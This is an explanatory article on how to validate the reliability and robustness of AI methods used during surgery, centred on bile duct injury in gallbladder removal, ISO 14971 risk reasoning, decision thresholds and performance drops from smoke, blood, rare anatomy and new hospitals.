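# Robustness and reliability requirements for data-driven methods used during surgery

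## What data-driven methods do during an operation

Surgeons perform more than 300 million operations a year worldwide, and about one patient in seven has a complication afterwards (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026, *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room*). Much of this surgery now produces digital data, such as video from a camera inside the body, readings from the anaesthetic monitors and the positions of tracked instruments. An intraoperative method is software trained on such data to produce output that people or machines act on during the operation, often within seconds. For example, a surgeon may use a coloured outline on a screen to help decide where to cut, an anaesthetist may give a drug in response to a warning, and an experimental robot may drive a needle to a position that the software computed.

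### Five kinds of method

Navigation is the oldest of the five. It combines a scan of the patient with measurements of where the instruments are, and shows the instrument's position on the scan, often beside a planned path. The surgeon uses this display to drill or place an implant. In spinal surgery, where screws pass through narrow bridges of bone next to the spinal canal, software trained on data now does parts of this work. *AI applications in lumbar and lumbosacral pedicle screw placement* groups the tasks into outlining bones, finding landmarks or implants, and registration, which means aligning the plan made before the operation with the patient's anatomy during it. A registration error is dangerous because it shifts everything at once, so a screw can look correctly placed on the screen when it is misplaced in the bone.

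Software that analyses surgical video needs no extra sensor in keyhole surgery, because the surgeon already works from a camera image. It returns the name of the current step, an outline around an organ, or an assessment of whether a safety step is complete. The surgeon then cuts, waits or exposes the tissue further.

Tissue classification identifies the type of tissue in a fresh sample from an optical image, a task otherwise done by a pathologist. The surgeon uses the result to decide whether to remove more tissue. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery* reports that a model built by Hollon and colleagues classified brain tumour samples within 2.5 minutes and with 94.6% accuracy, which matched the usual examination of a quickly frozen slice.

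Some software uses a stream of vital signs, such as blood pressure, to warn the anaesthetist before a patient gets into trouble. The anaesthetist then responds with fluids or drugs. In HYPE, a randomised trial of 60 patients that appears in the same review, such a warning system cut low blood pressure to about a quarter, on a measure combining how far and how long the pressure fell. *Surgical data science* describes work by other groups on predicting low oxygen and monitoring the spinal cord.

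Robot control is the only kind of data-driven method whose output can act on tissue without a person intervening. It turns camera images and position readings into movements. Most robots in today's operating rooms instead reproduce the surgeon's hand movements, which puts them at the bottom of the graded scale of autonomy. One exception is the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, which has joined pieces of pig bowel, outside the animal, with stitches about as precise and leakproof as those of expert surgeons.

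### Models, training data and confidence scores

Each method is built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values that turns an input into an output. Developers train the model on examples for which experts have supplied the right answer, called the training data. During training, a procedure adjusts the values until the model's outputs come close to the experts' answers. Developers hold back other examples, called the test data, because a model can do well on cases it was trained on but badly on new ones.

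For a trial in pituitary surgery, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation*, trained a model for segmentation, which means assigning every pixel of an image to a structure so that software can outline it. Two neurosurgical residents marked the anatomy by hand in 2,157 frames from the operations of 110 patients. The team trained the model on frames from 97 patients and tested it on frames from the other 13. The pituitary gland sits in the sella, a bony hollow at the base of the skull, with a carotid artery on either side that supplies the brain. On the test data, the model found 88.0% of the pixels that belonged to the sella and 13.6% of those that belonged to the carotid arteries.

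The team set no formal pass mark in advance but regarded the result for the sella as good enough to begin. They then retrained the same design on all 110 patients and kept adding new ones during the trial. This is a sensible use of scarce data, but the published test figures describe an earlier version of the model than the one used in the operating room.

The surgeon could display a confidence score, such as "Sella: 92%", beside the outline. The software calculated it by averaging the probabilities it had given to all the pixels it assigned to the structure. Khan and colleagues state that the score does not directly measure accuracy, so a score of 92% does not mean that the outline is right 92 times in 100. The average also excludes pixels that the model missed, so a carotid outline that leaves out most of the artery can still have a high score.

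### Reliability, robustness and irreversible error

Validation means gathering evidence that a method does what its clinical use requires. The two properties that matter most in validation are robustness and reliability, which people often treat as the same thing in everyday speech.

Reliability is the probability that a method works as required over a stated period or number of operations. Khan and colleagues enrolled eight patients, and their system for outlining the sella ran in six. In the other two, both on the same day, the computer failed to start properly before surgery, so the system produced no outline. The fault was unrelated to how well the model outlined the sella.

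Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those of development. A program can be reliable enough for the hospital that developed it but not robust enough for the same reliability to be expected at others. One example is EndoDigest, which searches the video of a gallbladder removal for the moment when the surgeon divides a particular duct, then extracts a short clip around that moment. At the centre that developed it, 91% of the clips from 100 test videos were good enough for a reviewer to judge whether the surgeon had taken the main safety step. Across four centres, the share fell to 75% of 144 clips and the average timing error doubled from about one minute to two, as Cosma, Molnar and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*.

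EndoDigest works on recordings, so a bad clip wastes some of a reviewer's time. An error is more serious when it is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo the harm, or that surgeons can undo it only in part and by operating again. The best-studied example comes from gallbladder removal.

### Gallbladder removal and the main bile duct

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel. To remove the gallbladder, the surgeon clips and cuts the cystic duct and the small artery beside it. The main bile duct must stay intact. Surgeons usually do this by keyhole surgery (laparoscopic cholecystectomy), and it is one of the most common operations. Surgeons remove about 800,000 gallbladders a year in the United States and 50,000 in the United Kingdom.

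Bile duct injury, the accidental cutting or clipping of the main bile duct, usually happens because the surgeon misidentifies the anatomy. Way and colleagues analysed 252 such injuries in 2003, using operative records and 22 original videotapes, and traced 97% of them to a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct. Poor technical skill was the primary cause in only 3%. Inflammation, scarring, bleeding or pulling too hard on the gallbladder can distort the view and contribute to the mistake. Because the error is one of recognition, developers of video methods have good reason to start with gallbladder removal.

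The reported rate of bile duct injury during cholecystectomy depends heavily on which injuries a study counts. Cosma and colleagues put the rate at 0.15–0.36% of operations for major injuries, and at 0.4–1.5% when minor injuries and bile leaks are included. Rates vary similarly across the 31 studies that Burns, Connor and colleagues (2025) pooled in *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy*, which covered 18,259 injuries in 6.5 million operations. A British study that counted only injuries needing reconstruction found a rate of 0.09%, while a Swedish study that used a broader definition found 1.46%.

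Injury rates also vary with the patients and the circumstances. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives a major injury rate of 0.1% in planned operations and 0.3% in emergencies. Among older Americans on Medicare, *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) reports injuries that needed reconstruction in 0.23% of ordinary keyhole operations and 0.72% of robot-assisted ones. Surgeons steered those robots throughout, so the higher rate is not evidence about learned control. Applied to the number of these operations performed in the United States, the range that Cosma and colleagues give for major injuries would mean between 1,200 and 2,900 injured patients a year.

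Repair depends on the damage. Doctors can often treat a small leak through an endoscope, or simply wait. A divided main duct usually calls for a Roux-en-Y hepaticojejunostomy, in which the surgeon joins what remains of the duct to a loop of small bowel, as *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury in 2025* explains. Surgeons often cannot operate at once, so patients first get stents or drains and wait some weeks for the inflammation to settle, according to *Four-Year Report of Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Repair*. Even after the repair, some patients develop narrowing, repeated infections of the bile ducts or liver damage, and need further procedures. Burns and colleagues cite an increase in mortality of up to threefold.

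The main defence is the critical view of safety, which Strasberg and colleagues described in 1995. Before clipping or cutting anything, the surgeon should have met three conditions, here as Alapatt, Eckhoff and colleagues (2025) state them in *The SAGES Critical View of Safety Challenge*:

- Two and only two tubular structures are visible entering the gallbladder.
- The hepatocystic triangle, the area between the cystic duct, the duct coming from the liver and the liver's lower surface, is clear of fat and fibrous tissue.
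- The lower third of the gallbladder is detached from the liver.

Guidelines universally recommend obtaining the critical view of safety, but surgeons often do not achieve it. Mascagni and colleagues note that video audits found it correctly achieved in 9–16% of operations. In severe inflammation, the view may be impossible or unsafe to obtain, and the surgeon should then change the plan, for instance by removing only part of the gallbladder.

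Papers disagree on how strong the evidence for the view is. Alapatt and colleagues write that it prevents over 97% of major injuries when surgeons apply it properly, but Burns and colleagues found no statistical link between the view and fewer injuries. The second finding is limited evidence against the view, because the studies that compared dissection techniques had too few injuries to show a difference, and in one series only 12.4% of operation notes described the view correctly. The anatomical case for the view remains strong, but showing that a video method helps surgeons achieve it does not show that the method prevents injuries.

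### The go/no-go model

*Artificial Intelligence for Intraoperative Guidance* (Madani, Namazi and colleagues, 2020) presents an early video method for this operation. The model marks a Go zone on the image, where dissection is safe, and a No-Go zone, where it is dangerous. The Go zone lies in the hepatocystic triangle, close to the lower edge of the gallbladder. The No-Go zone covers the deeper part of the triangle and the tissue around the main duct and the entrance to the liver. According to *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, three surgeons marked the zones by hand and a fourth checked their work.

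The collection was unusually broad for its time, with 2,627 frames from 290 videos by 153 surgeons at 136 institutions in 37 countries. Madani and colleagues tested the model by ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts, training on nine and testing on the tenth, and rotating until each part had been used for testing. They reported pixel accuracy of 0.94 for the Go zone and 0.95 for the No-Go zone. These figures overstate how well the model performs, because most of any frame belongs to neither zone and is easy to classify. The F1 score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the experts' zone to 1 for a perfect match, was 0.70 for Go and 0.83 for No-Go.

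*Validation of an artificial intelligence platform* (Laplante, Namazi and colleagues, 2022) reports a harder test, which compared the model with the consensus of six outside experts on 47 frames from 25 new videos. The F1 score for the Go zone dropped to 0.58, while the No-Go score held up better at 0.80. Accuracy for the Go zone was still 0.92, yet the model found only 52% of the area that the experts considered safe. Missing safe tissue mostly makes a surgeon more careful than necessary. Marking unsafe tissue as safe is more worrying, and about 30% of what the model marked as Go lay outside the experts' Go zone. Because the test used so few frames and a different panel of experts, some of the drop may reflect disagreement among surgeons rather than a failure of the model.

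In 2024, Protserov and colleagues trained lighter models that can run in real time on ordinary devices. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports that one of them found 82% of the Go zone, but only 48% of what it marked as Go was correct. This is arguably worse than finding less of the zone but marking it more accurately. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) used 73 videos to train a model that highlights the surface of the gallbladder and an "alert zone" to keep away from.

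Alapatt and colleagues describe a challenge, run by an American society of endoscopic surgeons, in which thirteen teams trained models to judge the three conditions of the critical view using 1,000 videos from 24 countries. The best improved on the earlier state of the art by up to 17% in relative terms. Cosma and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found 39 reports on developing or evaluating video methods of this kind. None showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

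## Why an error during surgery can cost more than an error in diagnosis

The go/no-go model marked some tissue as safe that the outside experts did not, but this harmed nobody because the frames came from recordings. In a live operation, the same mistake would do permanent harm only after four steps: the software produces a wrong output, the surgeon or a robot acts on it, nobody catches the error in time, and nobody can fully repair the damage. Errors in diagnostic software can cause permanent harm through the same four steps, but there are usually more chances to prevent it.

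People in the field have made this argument in general terms. The consensus paper *Surgical data science* says its subject involves the physical "manipulation of a target anatomical structure". *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues for the American society of endoscopic surgeons, warns that decisions guided by AI in the operating room may have "significant and irreversible outcomes". A developer can't tell from either statement how much better a surgical method has to be, so it helps to look at the steps one at a time.

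### From a wrong output to permanent harm

A model that reads chest scans and a model that outlines bile ducts both make mistakes, and a wrong output is no worse in surgery than in diagnosis until someone uses it.

During surgery, there can be less time to catch an error before someone acts on it. A laboratory result or scan report normally goes to a doctor, who compares it with the patient's symptoms and history and often responds to a surprising result by ordering another test. An outline on a surgical video overlays the tissue the surgeon is about to cut, so the surgeon can act on it within seconds. An experimental robot may act without a person checking the output first.

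There are also more opportunities to catch an error in diagnosis. The official guidance on device risk, reissued unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), gives the example of a manufacturer's calibration mistake that leads a laboratory to report a falsely high blood sugar result to a doctor. The laboratory may run control samples, and the doctor may doubt a number that does not fit the patient. Some checks are standard practice, such as taking two independent measurements before diagnosing type 2 diabetes. These checks work best against large errors. Doctors are likely to accept a wrong result if it is plausible.

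Surgeons can check too, by moving the camera, dissecting further or asking a colleague. But their main check is their own view of the same tissue, and that view was the source of the mistake in most of the bile duct injuries that Way and colleagues analysed. Hashimoto and colleagues describe two biases that also weaken this check: automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports an existing belief. In one of their examples, a surgeon who is sure of the anatomy dismisses the software's correct output and cuts the main bile duct.

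The timing of checks matters as much as their number. A radiologist who rereads a scan a week later may still find a tumour early enough to treat it, but someone who reviews a surgical video a week later can only explain an injury that has already happened.

An error during surgery can be harder to repair than an error in diagnosis. If a misdiagnosis leads a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug, the doctor can stop it, and many of its effects then fade. A surgeon who mistakenly cuts through a bile duct can reconstruct it but cannot restore the original.

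It is hard to show afterwards that a particular injury happened this way. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Reuters later investigated the injuries that followed (reprinted by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* (Tom's Hardware) states that reported incidents rose from eight to 100 after the change, and that some involved a punctured skull. These reports, made to the US Food and Drug Administration, are incomplete and do not show that the AI was the cause. The number of incidents also rises when more surgeons use a device.

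Injured patients allege in lawsuits that Acclarent lowered its safety standards. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that there is "no credible evidence" linking the AI to the injuries, according to a Ground News summary of the Reuters article. To settle the matter, investigators would need to know what the screen showed, where the instrument was and what the surgeon did next.

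### How the device standard combines probability and severity

Manufacturers already have a common method for reasoning about such chains in ISO 14971, *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

The guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards splits the probability into two parts:

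P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, in which someone is exposed to the danger. P2 is the probability that this situation then leads to harm. In the worked example of a damaged wire inside a device, four events have to coincide before the user is exposed to a live wire. Their probabilities are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so P1 is 1 in 100,000. P2, the probability that the user then dies, is 0.001, so the overall probability of death is 1 in 100 million.

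For a video method, the natural choice of hazardous situation is a wrong output on the surgeon's screen. P1 then covers the first step of the chain, and P2 covers the other three. The electrical example multiplies the probabilities of independent events, but the steps in surgery are often linked. Smoke makes the model more likely to produce an error and also blocks the surgeon's view, which makes the surgeon less likely to catch it. An estimate of P2 from operations with a clear view would therefore be too low.

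The guidance gives a five-level severity scale as an example. An injury that needs medical or surgical treatment is "serious". Permanent impairment or irreversible injury is one level higher, "critical", and only death ranks above it. A bile duct injury can be serious or critical. Similarly, European guidelines on consumer products allow authorities to put more effort into avoiding irreversible consequences than into preventing temporary discomfort, according to the text reproduced as the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *EU Injury Severity Rating Table*.

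The guidance lists software failure among the events whose probability is hard to estimate. When manufacturers cannot estimate the probability of harm, they should judge the risk by its severity alone and concentrate on preventing the hazardous situation or the harm. Developers of a learned model can estimate the probability of failure somewhat better, because they can count the model's errors on test data. But that count applies only to conditions like those of the test, so the cautious approach still makes sense for a new hospital or a rare anatomy.

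ISO lets each manufacturer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a company can comply with the standard without meeting any particular injury rate. In June, ISO (2026) published a companion document for devices that use machine learning, though not for those that use large language models or generative AI. In the final draft, ISO advises manufacturers to fix a device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, because test results could otherwise influence the criteria they choose. The pituitary team did not have this protection because it began its trial without a formal pass mark.

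A low error rate is not enough under this approach, because it leaves out severity. Haimerl and Reich (2025), in *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices*, examined 30 papers from the year to November 2022 and found that most did not weight errors by their clinical consequences. Their alternative gives each type of error a cost:

expected risk = (cost of a false alarm × number of false alarms) + (cost of a miss × number of misses)

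In a mathematical model with invented error rates, a tenfold change in the ratio of the two errors' severities increased the overall risk by up to 196%. For the go/no-go model, this method would assign a much higher severity to marking dangerous tissue as safe than to leaving safe tissue unmarked. Choosing these values is difficult because *Normalized risk-based evaluation of machine learning–based classification models* multiplies probability by severity, which requires someone to put a number on how severe a permanent injury is.

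### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a diagnostic method and a surgical method both err in 2% of cases. The percentages below are hypothetical. The middle row combines two steps of the chain: acting on the error and failing to catch it in time.

| Per 10,000 cases | Diagnosis | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 (2% of cases) | 200 (2% of cases) |
| Errors that reach treatment or tissue | 20 (10% of errors) | 100 (50% of errors) |
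| Patients with lasting harm | 4 (20% of those) | 60 (60% of those) |

With the same error rate, the surgical method harms 15 times as many patients. To do no more harm than the diagnostic method, its error rate e would have to satisfy

e × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.0004

which gives e ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. That is about 13 wrong outputs per 10,000 cases instead of 200.

The factor of 15 depends on the assumed percentages. If only 20% of surgical errors reached the tissue and 30% of those did lasting harm, the total would be 12 patients per 10,000, three times the figure for diagnosis. A better model is only one way to reduce harm. The team can also catch more errors, and halving the number that get through prevents as much harm as halving the model's error rate. If 50% get through, a team that doubles the number it catches would stop them all.

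A "case" here means an operation or a single decision to cut. A video model produces thousands of outputs in one operation, so an error rate of 2% per frame would mean something different from 2% per case.

### When to cut and when to look again

An error rate describes many operations, but a surgeon has to decide about one structure at a time. Let q be the probability that this structure is dangerous to cut, for instance because it is the main bile duct. A correct cut gains B and a wrong one costs H, both compared with not cutting. The average value of cutting is

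(1 − q)B − qH

and the value of not cutting is zero. Cutting is therefore the better choice only when (1 − q)B is greater than qH, which rearranges to

q < B/(B + H)

If a wrong cut does 99 times as much harm as a correct cut does good, the surgeon should cut only when q, the probability that the cut is wrong, is below 1%. If it does 999 times as much harm, the limit is 0.1%.

This is a version of the threshold model that Pauker and Kassirer developed for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the original equations, which compare the expected value of treating with that of not treating. The model also gives strict thresholds for some decisions outside surgery. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely because delay is dangerous,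 with a suspicious spot on the lung, where they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

Surgeons often have a further option, which is to look again before cutting. Suppose that q is below the threshold, so the surgeon plans to cut, and that a second look would settle the matter at a cost c in time or extra dissection. After the look, the surgeon cuts only if the structure is safe, so the average value is (1 − q)B − c. Subtracting the value of cutting at once leaves

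qH − c

The second look is worth taking whenever qH exceeds c.

A second look can be worthwhile even when cutting is better than not cutting. If the benefit of a correct cut (B) is 10 and the harm of a wrong one (H) is 1,000, cutting is better when the probability of error (q) is below about 1%. At a q of 0.5%, the expected harm qH is still 5, so the surgeon should accept any second look whose downside is less than 5, or half the benefit of a correct cut. A few minutes of further dissection in a planned operation will usually meet that condition. Software that shows a green light as soon as q falls below the threshold would encourage surgeons to skip a worthwhile check.

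Above the threshold, the surgeon would not cut without more information. A second look can still be useful because it may show that the cut is safe. The value of this second look is (1 − q)B − c.

Few second looks settle the matter completely. Pauker and Kassirer also derived thresholds for imperfect tests, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* applies to tuberculosis. In the surgical case, suppose that the look reveals a dangerous structure with probability s and wrongly stops a safe cut with probability f. Its value before a planned cut becomes

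sqH − f(1 − q)B − c

Running the same model on the next video frame is a poor second look because the two frames are nearly identical, so the model will probably repeat its mistake and s will be small. A different camera angle or further dissection gives the surgeon new information. The critical view of safety applies this principle by requiring the surgeon to expose more anatomy before cutting.

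Both rules need a trustworthy value of q, which a score such as "Sella: 92%" cannot provide. The harm from waiting, c, also varies. It may be very large during heavy bleeding, when a quick clip with an imperfect view may be the safer choice.

### Objections to the comparison

The most serious objection is that diagnostic errors also cause irreversible harm on a very large scale. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023) estimated that 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because of a missed or delayed diagnosis, with a plausible range of 598,000 to just over a million. They multiplied the number of new vascular events, infections and cancers by error and harm rates from earlier research, then extrapolated to all diseases. By comparison, the rates in the previous section imply at most about 2,900 major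 bile duct injuries a year in the United States.

Rates per patient are more useful than the totals for judging which kind of error is worse, because the totals mainly reflect how many diagnoses doctors make. For the dangerous diseases in the study, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1% of cases, and 4.4% of patients suffered serious harm as a result. About 40% of the errors therefore did serious harm, twice the share assumed for diagnosis in the table. Using 40% there would raise the harm from 4 to 8 patients per 10,000. If doctors also failed to catch half of the errors, as in the surgical column, the harm would be 40 per 10,000, close to the 60 for surgery. This comparison applies only to patients who have a dangerous disease, and most people who are screened do not have one.

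Newman-Toker and colleagues counted only missed and delayed diagnoses, but false positives can also do irreversible harm, for example when surgeons remove a healthy organ because of a mistaken cancer diagnosis. The guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards includes a question for makers of diagnostic tests about whether the treatment that follows a result would be irreversible, as the surgical removal of tissue is.

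Many errors during surgery do little damage. If software names the wrong step of an operation, the surgeon may ignore it. If a screw is off course and the surgeon notices before it injures a nerve, the surgeon can take it out and try again. The figure of 60% in the table is plausible for a wrongly divided duct but far too high for surgical software in general.

Surgeons also make mistakes without software, so the fair comparison is between surgeons who use a method and surgeons who do not. A method that sometimes causes an injury may still prevent more than it causes. Suppose that 30 patients in 10,000 suffer a major bile duct injury under current care, which is within the published range, and that a method would prevent a third of these. It would reduce injuries overall if it caused fewer than 10 new ones. If 30% of wrong outputs led to lasting harm, as in the surgical column, the method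 could make up to 33 errors per 10,000 operations, or 0.33%. This is more than twice the limit of 0.13% from the comparison with diagnosis. The acceptable error rate depends on how many injuries the method prevents, and it would be zero for a method that prevented none.

This is a strong objection, because it replaces an arbitrary comparison with the one that matters to patients. Researchers still have to show that the method prevents injuries, however, and no study has yet done so for gallbladder removal. The two kinds of error may also differ in how easily a team can catch them. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that AI systems can make mistakes with high confidence and less predictably than people do, and they advise hospitals to examine the type of error as well as the rate.

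Strict requirements can also harm patients by delaying effective methods. If a method could prevent a quarter of major bile duct injuries, each year of delay in using it for every gallbladder removal in the United States would leave roughly 300 to 700 patients with an avoidable injury. This is a good reason to test promising methods quickly, but a weaker reason to skip the tests, because nobody knows beforehand which methods would prevent injuries.

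### What raises the stakes

The objections show that how much evidence a method needs depends less on whether it is used in surgery than on how soon someone acts on its output, whether an independent check is possible before then, how much of the damage doctors can undo, and whether waiting is safe. The quality of current care also matters, because it determines how much a useful method could improve it. A scheme the FDA proposed in 2019 similarly ranks software by how much its output influences a medical decision and how serious the patient's condition is.

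Some diagnostic devices score high on these features. One example, from the Bureau of Indian Standards guidance, is a glucose sensor that controls an implanted insulin pump. The pump acts on each reading immediately, before any doctor sees it. Some intraoperative methods, such as blood pressure warnings, score low. If a warning is false, the anaesthetist may give an unnecessary drug, but can watch its effect on the monitor and correct the dose.

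Tissue classification during brain surgery falls in between. A surgeon who trusts a wrong result may irreversibly remove healthy brain tissue, but a pathologist can often examine a frozen section first. The go/no-go display has no such outside check, and an error can cause permanent damage. Its main advantage is that the surgeon can usually stop and look again during a planned gallbladder removal. A robot that cuts by itself has that advantage only if its designers enable it to detect when its output is uncertain and stop.

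## How smoke, blood, unusual anatomy and new hospitals degrade performance

A model's error rate on test data often does not hold in the operating room because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a method and the data it is applied to in use. In surgery, this difference can come from the image, the patient or the hospital.

### What changes between training and use

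Images degrade quickly and often. Burning tissue to stop bleeding produces smoke, blood lands on the lens, fast camera movement blurs the picture, and wet tissue causes glare. *Surgical-VQLA++* (2024) describes a benchmark with 19 simulated disturbances of this kind. In practice, most are brief and visible to the surgeon, who can, for example, wait for smoke to clear before trusting the display.

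Differences between patients last for the whole operation. Inflammation swells and scars the tissue around the gallbladder, a duct may follow an unusual course, and earlier surgery can leave scar tissue that hides landmarks. The picture may still be sharp, so the team cannot tell from the screen that the training data contained few similar cases.

Hospitals differ in their cameras, instruments, technique and order of steps. *Novel ways to explore surgical interventions in randomised controlled trials* compares two centres that perform gastric bypass, in which the surgeon makes a small pouch from the stomach and joins it to a lower part of the bowel. Surgeons at both centres went through the same six phases, but they formed the pouch fourth at one centre and second at the other. A model that relies on the usual order to recognise phases can fail at a new hospital even if the images look alike.

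### Why difficult anatomy is scarce in the data

Orimoto, Hirashita and colleagues (2025) report in *Development of an artificial intelligence system to indicate intraoperative findings of scarring* that the risk of bile duct injury depends on how much fibrosis and scarring inflammation has caused. Developers also have the least data on cases with dense scarring. Cosma and colleagues found that studies of video methods often excluded, underrepresented or poorly described patients with acute inflammation, dense scarring, active bleeding, unusual anatomy or previous procedures.

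Some of this scarcity is hard to avoid. Severe cases are a minority at any hospital. Experts cannot reliably outline a duct buried in scar tissue, so a team may discard the frame or accept a doubtful label. If the surgeon switches from keyhole to open surgery, the video ends just as the case becomes informative.

The major injury rates given earlier were 0.1% in planned gallbladder removals and 0.3% in emergency ones. If one operation in five were an emergency, emergencies would account for 43% of the injuries, and a developer who collected data only from planned operations would have no examples of the circumstances in which those injuries happen.

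Surgeons can already record difficulty with tools such as the Parkland scale, which *Learning from single timestamps* describes as a five-point grade of inflammation that they assign early in the operation from visible signs. Cosma and colleagues recommend reporting a model's performance separately for such grades.

### Three measures of robustness

The simplest measure is the drop from clean to degraded input:

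drop = score on clean input − score on degraded input

A small drop in performance does not by itself show that a model is robust, because a model that scores poorly on clean images has little room to drop further. Worst-group performance is the lowest score among the groups of patients or conditions that the testers defined in advance. External performance is the score at hospitals that supplied no training data. When there are several such hospitals, the lowest score is as informative as the average.

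A hypothetical example shows why the average can mislead. Suppose that a model judges the anatomy in 1,000 operations:

| Group | Operations | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary anatomy | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Severe inflammation | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Rare duct anatomy | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 962 | 96.2% |

The model's average accuracy is 96.2%, but it is wrong for most patients with rare anatomy, who make up 2% of patients and account for 12 of the 38 errors. An update could make the model worse for these patients without anyone noticing. If it raised accuracy to 99% for ordinary anatomy and cut it to 10% for rare anatomy, the average would rise to 97.2%.

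Average accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. At a referral hospital with 600 ordinary, 300 inflamed and 100 rare cases per 1,000, the original model would be right in 89.8% of operations, even with unchanged accuracy within each group.

### Instruments in smoke, blood and low light

The effect of smoke is hard to measure on real surgical video. Smoke appears only when a hot instrument touches tissue, so smoky frames also differ from clear ones in other ways, such as where the instruments are. To avoid this problem, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SegSTRONG-C*, recorded the movements of two surgical robot arms in front of animal tissue, then replayed the same movements while changing one condition at a time. They swapped the tissue in the background, added fake blood, ran a fog machine or turned down the camera light.

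The team recorded 17 sequences in this way and held a public competition in 2024. Competitors had to outline the instruments using models trained only on clean images from 11 sequences. The organisers tested these models on three other sequences. The scores below come from the organisers' own tests of existing models and measure overlap with the correct outline, on the same scale as the F1 score.

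| Model | Clean | New background | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| SAM 2 | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.858 | 0.730 | 0.463 |

UNet++ and nnU-Net perform equally well on clean images, but blood reduces nnU-Net's performance more than five times as much, a difference that tests on clean images alone would miss. SAM 2, a general-purpose model with no surgical training, did worst in the dark even though the organisers marked ten points in the first frame of each sequence to guide it.

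Smoke and blood also caused different kinds of error. Models sometimes labelled whitish smoke as an instrument, and they missed parts of instruments that were covered in blood. For a system that keeps a robot's tools away from tissue, missing an instrument tip could be much worse than detecting one that isn't there, but an overlap score does not distinguish between these errors.

Ding and colleagues then retrained two models on images from the degraded conditions to test whether the models had failed because the images were unfamiliar or because information was missing. UNet++ recovered to 0.966 in smoke, almost its clean score, so unfamiliarity explained nearly all of the loss. In low light it reached only 0.940, and Mask2Former reached 0.910 at best, compared with 0.958 on clean images. Training can't restore detail that the camera did not capture, but brighter lighting can let the camera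 capture it.

These results come from three test sequences with freely moving instruments, and metal tools are easier to find than a duct under fat. They are good evidence that ordinary disturbances can cause large drops in performance, but they do not show how large the drop would be for anatomy in a patient. Researchers can also sort ordinary surgical frames by condition, as in analyses of the earlier RobustMIS challenge.

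### The same operation at another hospital

In *Challenges in multi-centric generalization* (2024), Lavanchy, Ramesh and colleagues collected 70 gastric bypass videos from Bern and 70 from Strasbourg. Two surgeons labelled them all using the same list of 12 phases. The team trained a model on 40 videos from one hospital and tested it on 20 from each, then repeated the test after training on videos from both hospitals. The table gives the share of frames assigned the right phase, followed by the F1 score averaged over phases.

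| Training videos | Tested in Bern | Tested in Strasbourg |
|---|---|---|
| Bern | 85.3%, F1 0.62 | 64.4%, F1 0.33 |
| Strasbourg | 72.4%, F1 0.39 | 90.2%, F1 0.80 |
| Both | 85.6%, F1 0.61 | 90.2%, F1 0.82 |

In Strasbourg, the Bern model's accuracy was 26 percentage points lower than that of a model trained there, and its F1 score was less than half as high. The F1 score fell further because it gives short phases as much weight as long ones.

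Surgeons in Strasbourg routinely divide the fatty apron in front of the bowel and close two gaps in the tissue that anchors the bowel, while those in Bern often skip these steps. The average operation took 111 minutes in Strasbourg and 73 in Bern. Instruments, lighting and patients may also differ between the hospitals, and the experiment cannot separate their effects from that of technique.

Gallbladder removal follows a more standard sequence, but models can still fail in a new setting. *Towards Robust Algorithms for Surgical Phase Recognition via Digital Twin Representation* (2024) reports that a model with strong results on Cholec80, a widely used set of gallbladder videos, was tested on a set of robot-assisted operations and failed to identify the clipping and cutting phases, in which the surgeon divides the duct. The paper also presents a model that works from outlines and estimated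 depth instead of the raw image. It reached 99.8% accuracy on the robot-assisted set but only 67.9% on another, and it still lost some accuracy when image disturbances spoiled the outlines or depth estimates.

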